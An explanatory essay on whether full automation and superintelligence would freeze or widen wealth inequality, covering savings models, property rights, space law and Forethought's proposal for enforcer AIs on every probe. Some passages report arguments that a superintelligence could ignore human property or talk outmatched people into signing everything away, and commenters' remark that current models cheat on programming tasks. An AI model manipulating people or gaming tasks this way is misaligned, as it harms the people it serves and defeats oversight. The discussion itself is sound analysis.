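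But people own different kinds of capital. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. It doesn't help anyone make robots or computers, and the very rich won't want to live in it. Little of its value comes from the land itself, since the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most comes from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less.

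Companies would gain more from automation, and a small minority owns most of their shares. These are the figures for American households' holdings of public stock in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

On average, a household in the top 1% owns about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. The Gini coefficient for stock is probably well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. Ownership of young private companies, which may gain the most from AI, is even more concentrated.

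Trammell and Patel then argue that inequality would stop rising if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95, which is an illustration rather than an estimate. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Shares would then stay fixed, as in Alexander's summary of Rudolf, but they would be extremely unequal. Trammell and Patel expect shares to diverge instead, because the rich will probably save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns.

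### Why saving and returns would differ

If everyone has equally good AI advisers and takes the same risks, people who keep saving more than others will eventually be among the richest, whatever their reasons for saving and wherever they started. Rich people have historically saved more, so the high savers will often be those who start ahead.

Returns may differ because some investments have fixed costs. If a thorough analysis costs $1,000 a year, it takes 1% of a $100,000 fortune but only 0.01% of a $10 million one.

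The rich can also buy into private companies that most people cannot. When AI systems are the entrepreneurs, their owners will also keep the part of a young firm's gains that now goes to founders and early employees.

Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology. If a start-up publishes a new robot design, the design loses some of its value. Keeping it secret leaves small investors unable to judge what the firm is worth, but a large fund can pay experts to inspect the design in private. Rising inequality would also give firms less reason to sell shares to the public. If a few people owned nearly everything, few firms would pay for a stock-market listing to raise what little money everyone else had.

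A small difference in access to private investments could matter as much as a difference in patience. Suppose private firms return 30% a year and public firms 20%. An investor who holds both in proportion to their size earns 21.9%, while one who can buy only public shares earns 20%.

Trammell later became less worried about this. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he told Patel that he estimated private companies, excluding tiny ones, at well under 20% of the American market. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long and guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier. AI could help by making it cheaper to value secret technology or to pool small savings. The case that returns will be unequal is therefore weaker than the case that saving will be unequal.

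### How far fortunes could diverge

Suppose capital earns 20% a year for everyone, however much of it there is. Two families start with equal fortunes, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume. Each does best by spending a fixed fraction of its wealth every year, equal to its discount rate. If the patient family's discount rate is 1% and the impatient family's is 3%, their fortunes grow at 19% and 17%. The ratio between them after t years is

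e^((0.19 − 0.17)t) = e^(0.02t).

After a century, the patient family is about 7 times as rich as the impatient one. The impatient family's fortune has also grown to about 24 million times its original size, whereas in Becker's economy this family would have lost its capital.

Physics would stop this growth before the ratio became astronomical. Power use can double about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's full output. If the economy grows at 19% a year, this takes about 160 years, by which time the patient family is about 25 times as rich as the impatient one.

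Patient owners might take over most of the economy in that time, but only if they already owned a substantial share of it. In the next table, everyone else has a discount rate of 3%. Growth takes slightly longer to reach the ceiling when impatient owners hold more of the capital.

| Patient owners' share at the start | Years until growth ends | Their share when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 164 | 96% |
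| 10% | 171 | 77% |
| 1% | 178 | 26% |
| One billionth | 179 | 36 billionths |

Faster growth makes these families less unequal when they reach the ceiling. Their growth rates differ by two percentage points whatever the return, so with a higher return they reach the ceiling sooner and the difference has less time to compound.

| Return on capital | Growth of the two fortunes | Years until growth ends | Final ratio, from equal starts |
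|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% and 2% | 762 | 4.2 million to 1 |
| 20% | 19% and 17% | 160 | 25 to 1 |
| 100% | 99% and 97% | 31 | 1.9 to 1 |

Unequal returns would change this result. Suppose both families have a discount rate of 1%, but one earns 25% and the other 20%. Their fortunes grow at 24% and 19%, and the ratio between them rises about 570-fold before growth ends. If the family with the lower return has a discount rate of 3% instead, the ratio rises about 7,300-fold. If both returns were five times as high and both discount rates stayed at 1%, the ratio would still rise about 470-fold. Very fast growth therefore limits the effect of patience much more than the effect of better investments.

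The result also depends on how much people save when returns are high. At a 20% return, the patient family saves 95% of its income and the impatient one 85%. If they instead saved 80% and 20%, as the two owners in the earlier example did, their fortunes would grow at 16% and 4%, and the ratio between them would rise more than 8 billion-fold. Evidence that rich people save a larger fraction of their income comes from economies with much lower returns, so it doesn't settle which of these patterns would hold after full automation.

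The ceiling doesn't limit the ratio, though, because the patient family can keep buying capital from the impatient one after growth ends. The ratio keeps rising about sevenfold every century. Inequality could still grow "without bound" in this sense, but only if the families stay equally different and nothing stops the impatient one from selling.

### Heirs who cannot spend the fortune

Heirs have squandered many fortunes. In a fully automated economy, heirs would have even more reason to be careful, because nobody could earn the money back by working. Trammell and Patel expect families to bind their descendants in advance.

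A trust can pay heirs an income without letting them spend the capital. Until one or two centuries ago, many Western countries also allowed the fee tail, which kept land in a family by preventing heirs from selling it. AI might make such commitments stronger, since an AI may be easier to commit to a policy than a person is. If a trust's rules could hold for centuries, a dynasty would no longer need every generation to be patient.

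Charities could grow for the same reason. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% and spent 5% would still grow by 15% a year.

Wages also help each new generation get started. Young workers save part of their pay for retirement, and the capital they build up raises the wages of later workers. Without wages, the young would depend on what their parents gave them and when. At 20% a year, $100,000 grows to about $2.2 billion in 50 years if nobody spends any. If parents kept their wealth until they died, their children could be relatively poor for most of their lives and enormously rich at the end. Trammell and Patel think parents might respond by giving much earlier.

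### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poorer countries have many workers who could produce much more with better equipment, so importing machines and methods raises output quickly. Once machines can replace those workers, this advantage disappears. If one country has ten times as much capital per person as another, and both save the same share of income and earn the same return on capital, its income per person stays about ten times as high.

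Natural resources may help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil, for example. But natural resources generate only about 5% of world income, and poor countries often don't own theirs (foreigners own about half of South Africa's).

In the interview with Patel, Trammell suggests that poor countries start investing in the companies that will benefit from AI, through state funds or by subsidising their citizens' investments. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful that these countries could benefit without owning much. If freely available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, Nigeria could soon have AGI too. He compares this to mobile banking, which is more common in Nigeria than in Germany. But a country would also need robots and power stations to turn a free model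 into much physical output.

### Who would inherit

Trammell and Patel expect the world to go to people who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They contrast this with the idea that the world will go to groups with high birth rates. A growing population can earn a growing share of income when income comes from labour, but when it comes from capital, having more children means a smaller inheritance for each child.

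In this argument, a starting fortune matters mainly if it gives its owner access to higher returns. Trammell and Patel advise readers who want a noticeable share of the future to start saving early and take unusually large risks until they are among the richest. They add that most people who try this will probably go bust.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from these premises as a matter of basic maths. But he rejects several of Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions, including that people will stay in control and that AI systems won't own most of the capital. Other critics dispute the economics.

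### Albrecht's objections

Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel treat an extreme case as the default. For labour's share of income to reach zero, either people must have no comparative advantage over machines in any task, or capital must grow forever. If returns eventually fell too low for people to keep saving, capital's share might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

That could still produce extreme inequality. If a handful of people owned all the capital and everyone else shared the wages equally, the Gini coefficient for income would roughly equal the capital share, at 0.7 or 0.8. Labour's share would not have to reach exactly zero either. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, it would fall from 70% to less than a millionth after 44 doublings of capital per worker.

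Albrecht's point matters more for people with no capital, who could live well and save if wages still made up 20% or 30% of a much larger economy. Wages would also keep giving new families a way to build fortunes, as they do in the model by Benhabib and colleagues.

He also argues that rapid progress makes equipment lose value quickly. Better chips can make older ones nearly worthless while they still work. If capital loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn at least 33% of its price a year. Capital can grow forever only if new machines keep earning that much, however many already exist.

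Returns in an automated economy might stay above this hurdle for a long time. If the economy could double every 14 months, as the estimates based on American industry tables suggest, it would grow at about 59% a year after replacing worn-out equipment. Even if obsolescence reduced owners' returns by another 30 percentage points, they would still earn about 29% a year. Limited land, minerals or energy could eventually push the return below the hurdle, but 44 doublings would take only about 51 years at the higher rate and 105 at the lower one.

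Lower returns wouldn't necessarily prevent divergence either. In the example with the patient and impatient families, cutting the return from 20% to 5% slows the growth of both fortunes but leaves the two-point gap between their growth rates unchanged. Depreciation that is the same for everyone slows growth without making people equally patient.

Jones and Tonetti give a stronger reason to doubt that such growth will come soon. In their model, fitted to historical data, automation speeds up growth only slowly because output is limited by the tasks that people still do. For example, if a job has ten equally long steps and machines do nine of them instantly, output can rise at most tenfold. Trammell and Patel's argument applies once machines can do the tenth step too, but until then, extra capital still raises wages.

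Albrecht's last objection is to the taxes on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, investments must earn 8% before tax, so people build fewer machines. Workers then produce less, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

Taxing capital can reduce wages, which is a serious objection while most people still live on them. After full automation there would be few wages left to reduce, and the main drawback would be slower growth. Trammell and Patel argue that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend on saving, but that limiting inequality would require the tax anyway.

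### Could people keep earning through new work?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson objects that people have always found new work when machines took their old jobs. According to *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, one of his examples is podcasting, which he expects to remain a human activity even after AGI. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people would keep some jobs even if AI could do them better, because energy and computing power would be limited and AI's owners would use it where it earned the most.

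Imas has some experimental evidence that people value human work for its own sake. He and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print, and bidders offered much more when a person had made it than when AI had. The premium depended partly on rarity. When told there were 500 copies, bidders offered much less for the human print but about the same for the AI one. This suggests that some people will pay for a connection with an artist, but it doesn't show how much of a very rich economy's spending would go to human work.

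In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could make a large difference. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is what machines provide and L is what other people provide. Machines can add up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But as machine-made goods become plentiful, another one adds almost nothing, and its price collapses. With L fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work changes as follows:

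| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero, because machines will keep producing new kinds of goods and people may not run out of things to buy. In his example, a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that once automation gave people enough horses, yogurt and yurts, they would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

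Competition could also keep machine-made goods valuable. An army's strength depends on how many weapons its rivals have, so countries might want more weapons no matter how many they already had. People also have limited time, so they might not watch human performers if machines offered something much more enjoyable, just as they don't ride slow horses merely because horses are cheap.

Differences in saving make Trammell's case stronger. Suppose one rich person soon has enough machine-made goods and spends the rest of their money on human services, while another always wants more machines, perhaps to explore space or live longer. The second has more reason to save and will eventually own most of the wealth. What the economy produces then depends mostly on what that person wants, even if everyone else would rather pay human artists.

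Imas replies that people who accumulate great fortunes have usually wanted admiration, and in the past they eventually spent their money on things like libraries. Trammell answers that some people have always wanted to keep accumulating, but they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives or stronger trusts could let the accumulation continue. His argument requires only one such person, whose fortune keeps growing faster than everyone else's.

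Imas also distinguishes between using a technology and owning it. Electricity companies supply something everyone needs, but much of the benefit has gone to their customers, whereas social media companies kept more of the gains. If AI turns out more like electricity, its developers may not become extraordinarily rich, and investors could share in the gains by owning ordinary companies. People without wages would still need income to pay for what AI produced, and using a cheap service would not give them a growing share of the world's capital.

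### Is capital starting to reproduce itself?

Trammell discussed this question on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (2026) and gave a figure in his interview with Patel. He proposes measuring the share of a product's price that goes to capital across its whole supply chain, because a factory with no workers might still depend on people who mine its metals or build its machines.

In a hypothetical example, a computer sells for $100. The manufacturer pays $30 to the owners of its capital, $20 to its workers and $50 for parts. The parts maker pays $20 to its owners and $30 to its workers. The manufacturer's owners receive only 30% of the price, but owners across the supply chain receive 50%. If machines could make the computer and everything used to produce it, the owners' share would approach 100%.

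Trammell says that the figure for American computers and electronics is about 50% and has been very stable. By this measure, even a highly automated industry depends heavily on human work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025) gives a narrower measure, the cost of the industry's own capital as a share of its total production. That share was 16% in 2000, 34% in 2020 and 30% in 2024. These figures don't include the workers who made the industry's parts and equipment, so the rise since 2000 doesn't necessarily show a move towards automation.

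A rise in Trammell's measure would be evidence that machines were becoming able to reproduce themselves. It wouldn't show who owned the machines or guarantee that capital's share of the whole economy would rise. If machines made more computers than people had good uses for, their prices could fall so fast that total spending on computers shrank. Patel notes that the share of the economy that goes to computing has fallen over time, despite an enormous increase in the number of transistors.

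AI may be changing this. Patel points out that Nvidia's H100, a chip for running AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. Demand for computing may be growing fast enough to keep returns high for those who own the chips, but a temporary chip shortage could also explain the higher price.

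## 2026: would a superintelligence that honours property freeze the gaps or widen them?

The arguments for frozen shares and for diverging shares both assume that people will still own things after machines take over all work. Critics of *Capital in the 22nd Century* attacked that assumption within days of its publication.

### Would property survive?

Zvi Mowshowitz lists what Trammell and Patel's conclusion requires besides the economics. People must survive, remain the main owners of capital, and be able to make sensible investment decisions even though machines think far better than they do. Everyone must keep respecting private property, even when one person owns a galaxy. For the taxes Trammell and Patel propose to work, a human government must still be able to collect them. Mowshowitz sees no good reason to expect these conditions to hold. He also notes that a heavy wealth tax is itself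 a mild way of not respecting property.

Even if a superintelligence protected all owners equally, AIs could legally come to own most of the capital, and it would then protect their ownership too. Assadi, among others, has suggested giving AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz argues that AIs would find it hard to do business without such rights, but would end up owning nearly everything with them. Suppose AIs start with 0.1% of all capital, everyone earns 20% a year, and people spend 3% of their wealth each year while AIs spend nothing. AIs would own half of all capital after about 230 years. If AIs earned 25% by investing better, it would take about 86 years.

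Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, objects that people treat human property law like a law of physics. He compares relying on it to waving a crayon ownership claim at the sea.

Simon Lermen developed this objection in *On Owning Galaxies* in January 2026. Property titles are entries in government databases and matter only because someone has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A superintelligence that handed the universe to people would give up its own plans for it, and people might later replace that superintelligence with another AI. Several AIs might respect each other's property because war would use more resources, but they would have no need to include people in the agreement.

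Lermen also makes two arguments that don't assume a hostile AI. An AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. And an AI that strictly obeyed property law could still persuade people to sign everything away, because they would be hopelessly outmatched in any negotiation.

Scott Alexander replied in the comments, agreeing that people would get nothing if AI turned against them. He thinks an AI might redistribute all wealth on moral grounds, but that this would be hard to achieve and companies have no reason to try. He sees a strong chance of a third outcome, in which existing law, including property law, carries over. AI companies already train their models to follow a written specification, much like instructions for a good remote worker, that tells them to serve their users, obey national law and defer to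 the board in certain cases. If superintelligence comes soon after AIs of this kind, companies may have little time to change their approach. The rich people and officials involved would also want existing law to carry over.

Other commenters doubted that training a model on a specification gives it the goal of following one, since current models still cheat on programming tasks. They also pointed out that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as law enforcers. Another objection is that most shareholders have no influence over the specification, so a chief executive could rewrite it to serve himself. Alexander answered that the executive would have to replace the safety staff with competent people willing to betray everyone else, then retrain the models over several months without anyone alerting the government. He compared this to a hospital's chief executive trying to have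 the hospital poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

Alexander describes a way for property to survive, but he doesn't show that this is the likely outcome. If property survives as he describes, because AIs obey national law, it is only as secure as that law. A parliament could vote to tax large fortunes, and the AIs would help collect the money. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters keep control and inequality becomes extreme.

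### What honouring property could mean

Suppose property survives and no government redistributes it. The effect on shares still depends on what the superintelligence protects.

At a minimum, the superintelligence might only prevent theft and confiscation. This wouldn't freeze shares of wealth, because owners could still save different amounts. In the earlier example of two families who start equal and both earn 20% a year, the thrifty family's fortune grows two percentage points faster because the family spends less. But its heirs could still waste the money. If one heir in four squandered nine-tenths of the fortune, as in another earlier example, almost all of this advantage would disappear. After a thousand years, the thrifty family would typically be only about twice as rich as the other.

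Protecting only property titles would also leave many people exposed. A bank deposit is a promise by the bank to pay, so savers would depend on the bank's willingness to keep it.

If the superintelligence also enforced contracts, trusts and wills forever, the thrifty family's founder could forbid the heirs from spending the capital. The full two-point advantage would then last, and after a thousand years the thrifty family would be about 485 million times as rich as the other. Most of this gap would develop after physical growth had ended, as the thrifty family bought what the other sold.

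Enforcing every contract would also mean collecting every debt, however old, and holding people to bargains they made with far more capable AIs. But it could protect small owners. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* mentions spendthrift clauses, which stop the beneficiaries of a trust from selling or pledging their future payments. A poor family could use such a clause to keep its stake.

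If a superintelligence recognised first arrival as ownership, people could own stars. Without an enforcer, whoever reaches a star first keeps it only as long as they can defend it. A guaranteed title is worth more, so people would spend more to win it. In the earlier example, two equal owners competing for a galaxy each spend a quarter of its value if the winner is sure to keep it, but only an eighth if they think the winner has an even chance of keeping it. Guaranteeing the title without restraining the race would therefore double the waste compared with the even-chance case.

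The superintelligence might instead give everyone equal investment returns, perhaps by putting all savings into one fund. The rich would lose any advantage from better advice or access to private companies. But the thrifty family in the example would still pull ahead, because both families already earn the same return.

| What the superintelligence guarantees | Effect on shares | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
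| Present titles only | They usually diverge, but this can reverse | People save different amounts, and heirs can waste fortunes |
| Titles, contracts, trusts and wills | They diverge for longer | Trusts keep thrifty families' fortunes whole |
| All of these and ownership by arrival | They diverge most if money buys speed, but may stay the same or converge if it buys only extra chances | The fastest ships take every unclaimed star |
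| Equal returns for everyone | They freeze only if everyone also saves at the same rate | Savers can still buy from spenders |

A superintelligence couldn't keep everyone's share of wealth exactly as it is while leaving owners free to use their property as they can now. It would have to stop some people from saving more than others, and limit large gifts and risky private ventures.

### Nobody owns a star yet

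Protecting existing property rights doesn't determine who gets the stars, because nobody owns one. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, and 109 countries, including the United States, had joined it by 2020. Under Article II, outer space and everything in it is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A country therefore wouldn't gain any right to a star by sending the first probe there. But under Article VIII, owners keep their rights to objects they launch, including things they land or build on another world.

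Lawyers disagree about how far the ban extends. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* identifies two disputed points: whether the ban covers private owners as well as states, and whether it covers resources already removed from the ground. An article in The Space Review argues that companies may not appropriate anything either, because the treaty makes states responsible for what private organisations do in space.

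The U.S. Congress sided with the miners in the *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015). Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, American citizens may own, use and sell any space resource they obtain through commercial recovery, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. A space resource is any non-living resource in place in outer space, including water and minerals. According to another article in The Space Review, land is non-living too, so the law leaves it unclear what people can own.

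In 2020, President Trump ordered officials to seek international support for this approach. His order declares that the United States does not view space as a global commons. It also rejects the 1979 Moon Agreement, which *Space governance*, by 80,000 Hours, describes as an attempt to set fairly demanding rules on natural resources in space. Only 18 countries had ratified the agreement. According to another article in The Space Review, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have also passed laws on space mining, and talks continue at the United Nations.

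Owning a little ice mined on the Moon is very different from owning the Moon. This difference could disappear if machines used up whole worlds, as building a swarm of solar collectors might use up Mercury. Under a literal reading of the American rule, whoever extracts material owns it, so the first to arrive could end up owning an entire planet in pieces without ever claiming the planet. Under the strictest reading of the treaty, no one could own any of it.

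A superintelligence told to respect existing law would therefore have to choose between these readings, or ask people to choose. It might face that choice well before anyone could reach another star. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that the first such swarm is 10 to 35 years away and would probably give its builder a decisive advantage. The treaty may not last that long, since any state can leave it on one year's notice.

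The World Economic Forum's *Could space mining benefit everyone?* (2016) proposes one alternative to letting the first arrivals keep what they take. An international body would license space mining and charge a royalty, and a fund would then pay an equal yearly dividend to every adult on Earth. The proposal treats space as belonging to everyone, so it presents the dividend as a return to owners rather than redistribution.

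How the stars are divided could matter far more than whether existing wealth is protected. Suppose the superintelligence protects the fortunes of the family with $10 million and the family with $100,000, and these two are the only claimants to stars worth $10 billion. If they divide the stars in proportion to their wealth, the richer family stays 100 times as rich as the other. If they divide the stars equally, their fortunes differ by only about 0.2%. If the richer family uses faster ships to claim every star, it ends up about 100,000 times as rich as the other, before the cost of the ships.

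### An enforcer on every probe

Enforcing any of these rules between galaxies would be difficult. Forethought argues in its August 2026 proposal that punishing violations afterwards would not work. Suppose an aggressor conquers a galaxy 2 million light years from its nearest neighbour. The neighbours learn about it 2 million years later, and their ships need at least as long to get there, so the aggressor has at least 4 million years to enjoy the galaxy. The neighbours may never respond, because each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the response to someone else.

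Long-distance contracts have the same problem. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who each promise to use some of their resources as the other wishes. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl keeps his promise for about 2 million years before he finds out.

Forethought proposes putting an enforcer in place before anyone breaks a rule. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligence called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain the strongest power in the colony, which might require it to monitor industry and make sure that no new superintelligence could challenge it.

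It would stop colonists from taking other people's stars, causing astronomical suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It could also monitor and enforce contracts between distant colonies if both sides wanted, and it might collect taxes for public goods such as defence. Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves.

The nightwatchman would prevent ships from leaving unless they carried a copy of it and obeyed any rules against racing. Forethought doesn't specify these rules, but they could limit ships' speed or fuel use. In Hanson's race, lineages get ahead by leaving each star slightly earlier than their rivals. If every colony had to follow the same launch rules, nobody could get ahead that way. And if the enforcer at the destination recognised only the star's assigned owner, there would be no reason to arrive first.

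Forethought isn't sure how much waste this would prevent, because it may be impossible to harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it in a race. If colonists can fly directly to other galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg proposed, there may be little waste to prevent. The case for enforcement would then rest more on preventing conquest and disasters.

The plan also requires everyone to comply from the start. A single probe that left without a nightwatchman could found colonies outside any enforcer's control, much as one group of escaped colonists could undo the ban on interstellar travel that Hanson discussed. Forethought suggests delaying launches until people have had time to decide on the rules and technology is close to its limits, so that the enforcers know which dangers to guard against. Ord's estimates suggest that little would be lost by waiting if nobody left early.

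### Forethought's doubts about its own plan

Forethought wants the enforcers to be perfectly reliable. If colonists settled 10²² stars and one enforcer in a trillion failed, 10 billion star systems would have no working enforcer. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software could reduce the failure rate enough.

Those failures would be independent, but a bug in a shared design could affect every colony at once. Using different designs reduces this risk but raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If all colonies used the same design, there would be a 1% chance that every enforcer was flawed. With 100 independent designs, it would be almost impossible for all of them to be flawed, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. One could be enough for disaster if a single star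 system can destroy everything around it, though physicists don't know whether this is possible.

Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might need to watch every large industrial site in its star system, and says nobody should trust a present-day government with such power. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It expects such guarantees to become possible eventually, but nobody can give them yet.

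Another danger is locking in bad rules. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could block moral and social progress, while dangerous people may find ways around rules that are too narrow, or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Forethought would let legitimate authorities, such as a vote of everyone, send updates to all the nightwatchmen. But an update sent from Earth would take millions of years to reach another galaxy, and a colony that cosmic expansion had carried out of contact would be stuck with the last rules it received.

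Forethought also considers having the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once colonists have settled every reachable star and the galaxies can no longer affect one another. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to others. The shutdown would also weaken ownership from afar, because people living in a distant galaxy could ignore a title held by someone on Earth and keep the galaxy for themselves.

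### Who gains from enforcement

Until then, enforcement could prevent a wasteful race while making the initial division of the stars permanent. In the earlier example, one person owns 99% of a galaxy, another owns 1%, and a second galaxy is unclaimed. The table compares two kinds of race with two divisions that a superintelligence might enforce. In the race for speed, the richer owner spends just enough to ensure she wins, and the poorer one doesn't try.

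| Rule for the second galaxy | Richer owner's final holdings | Poorer owner's final holdings | Ratio | Galaxies wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in which money buys extra chances | 1.80 galaxies | 0.10 | 18 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Race in which money buys speed | 1.98 | 0.01 | 198 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Enforced division by present wealth | 1.98 | 0.02 | 99 to 1 | 0 |
| Enforced equal division | 1.49 | 0.51 | 2.9 to 1 | 0 |

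If money buys extra chances, the poorer owner gets five times as much from the race as from an enforced division by wealth, even though the race destroys a twentieth of what the two owners could have had. But she gets twice as much from the enforced division as from the race if money buys speed. Small owners therefore have good reason to ask how a superintelligence would divide the stars before they agree to let it enforce anything.

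Permanent property rights wouldn't freeze the distribution of wealth if people could sell what they owned. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares such a system to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group had gained control. A superintelligence that protected every voluntary sale would allow ownership of galaxies to concentrate in the same way.

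The first allocation also doesn't have to cover everything. The same essay suggests assigning only the stars within 1,000 light years at first, then deciding later who gets each further shell of the same thickness. The first shell contains far less than a trillionth of the reachable volume, so later generations could still decide who gets almost all of it. An enforcer would still have to keep people away from stars that nobody owned yet, but it would be protecting people's ability to choose later rather than a permanent division made at the start.

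It may be easier to agree on such a rule early. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, argues that governments care less about the distant future than humanity as a whole should. They might therefore give up claims to faraway stars to show that they want to cooperate, though 80,000 Hours admits they may not do so in practice. The opportunity could disappear long before anyone launches a probe, because once people can sell claims to galaxies for money to spend on Earth, even those who care nothing about the distant future will have a reason to fight over them.

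## 2026: does an astronomical gap matter if everyone is rich?

A superintelligence could enforce a very unequal division of the stars and still leave the poorest people richer than anyone alive today. Some writers think those people would have nothing to complain about.

### Having enough

Zvi Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. He finds it perfectly acceptable for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies while other people live on the equivalent of $10 million a year. He would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth if neither he nor the people he loves aged or died. He would require a stable political order that lets people enjoy their income in peace.

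For eight billion people, that income would cost $80 quadrillion a year, roughly 700 times current world output. Paying it out of 1% of output would require the economy to grow about 70,000-fold, or 16 doublings. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach about eight times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even the poor might therefore depend on resources in space, which gives them a practical interest in who controls them.

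The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of Mowshowitz's kind of view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that if everyone has enough, it makes no moral difference whether some have more. On this view, poverty is bad because poor people lack things they need, which would explain why few people pity a millionaire for having less than a billionaire.

*Why not More Equality?* describes why this puzzles people who think shares should be equal unless there is a good reason for a difference. It puzzles them because the doctrine tolerates gaps above the threshold even if nobody's choices, effort or sacrifice justify them. For example, an heir might own galaxies only because an ancestor held the right stocks when machines took over all work.

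### The levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit (1991) discussed the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose one person owns 1,000 galaxies and another owns one, and an accident destroys 999 of the first person's galaxies. The two are now equal, but nobody is better off. Anyone who holds this view has to say that the accident improved things in one respect, which most people find hard to accept.

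A moderate egalitarian can answer that the accident still made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that a theory can give sensible verdicts overall and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection, for instance by denying that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. If a murderer lived happily for a million years after killing his victims, many people would see something wrong with his good fortune, even if ending it would help nobody.

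The levelling-down objection has little force against sharing. If the owner of 1,000 galaxies gives one to someone who has only one, the recipient gains. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, so the gift is good, while nothing about the accident is. Someone can therefore accept the objection and still want a much more equal division of galaxies.

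In the same 1991 lecture, he separates people who think inequality is bad wherever it occurs from people who object only to unjust treatment. The second group may not object to a naturally uneven distribution of resources, but they may still believe that anyone who hands out resources nobody has earned should do so equally. This would apply to a government or a superintelligence assigning unowned stars. With about 20 billion reachable galaxies and eight billion people, an equal share would be 2.5 galaxies per person.

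### The fear of a permanent underclass

In a post on Astral Codex Ten about owning a moon, Scott Alexander addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years to escape a "permanent underclass". He thinks rule by a few oligarchs occupies only a narrow range of possible outcomes between extinction and abundance for everyone. Most of the post is advice about how to live. He says future historians may study this generation for millions of years, so he urges readers to do something worth remembering instead of starting a dull software company to own a slightly bigger moon.

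Alexander explained the economics more plainly in *Open Thread 415* and admitted that he had probably got the tone wrong. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million, and redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He also warns that people who lose their jobs before the growth arrives could suffer badly, so he still recommends some savings.

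He doubts that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the transition, the difference between the families with $100,000 and $10 million, brings much more than pride. But he calls oligarchy a serious concern, along with coups by the heads of AI companies, and says people should fight these dangers directly, since getting a little richer wouldn't make anyone an oligarch.

The fear could do harm even if he is right about the money. People who expect their place in the world to become permanent on a certain day have a reason to take reckless risks before then and to oppose safety rules that might delay their gains.

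### How much better is a thousand galaxies than one?

Whether the gap matters depends on how value rises with resources. Value could be linear, so that doubling resources doubles it, or logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. In the table, logarithmic value is the number of tenfold increases over the power an average person uses today, about 2,500 watts.

| What a person owns | Logarithmic value | Linear value, in galaxies |
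|---|---|---|
| An average share of today's power | 0 | Almost 0 |
| One average galaxy | 33 | 1 |
| 1,000 galaxies | 36 | 1,000 |
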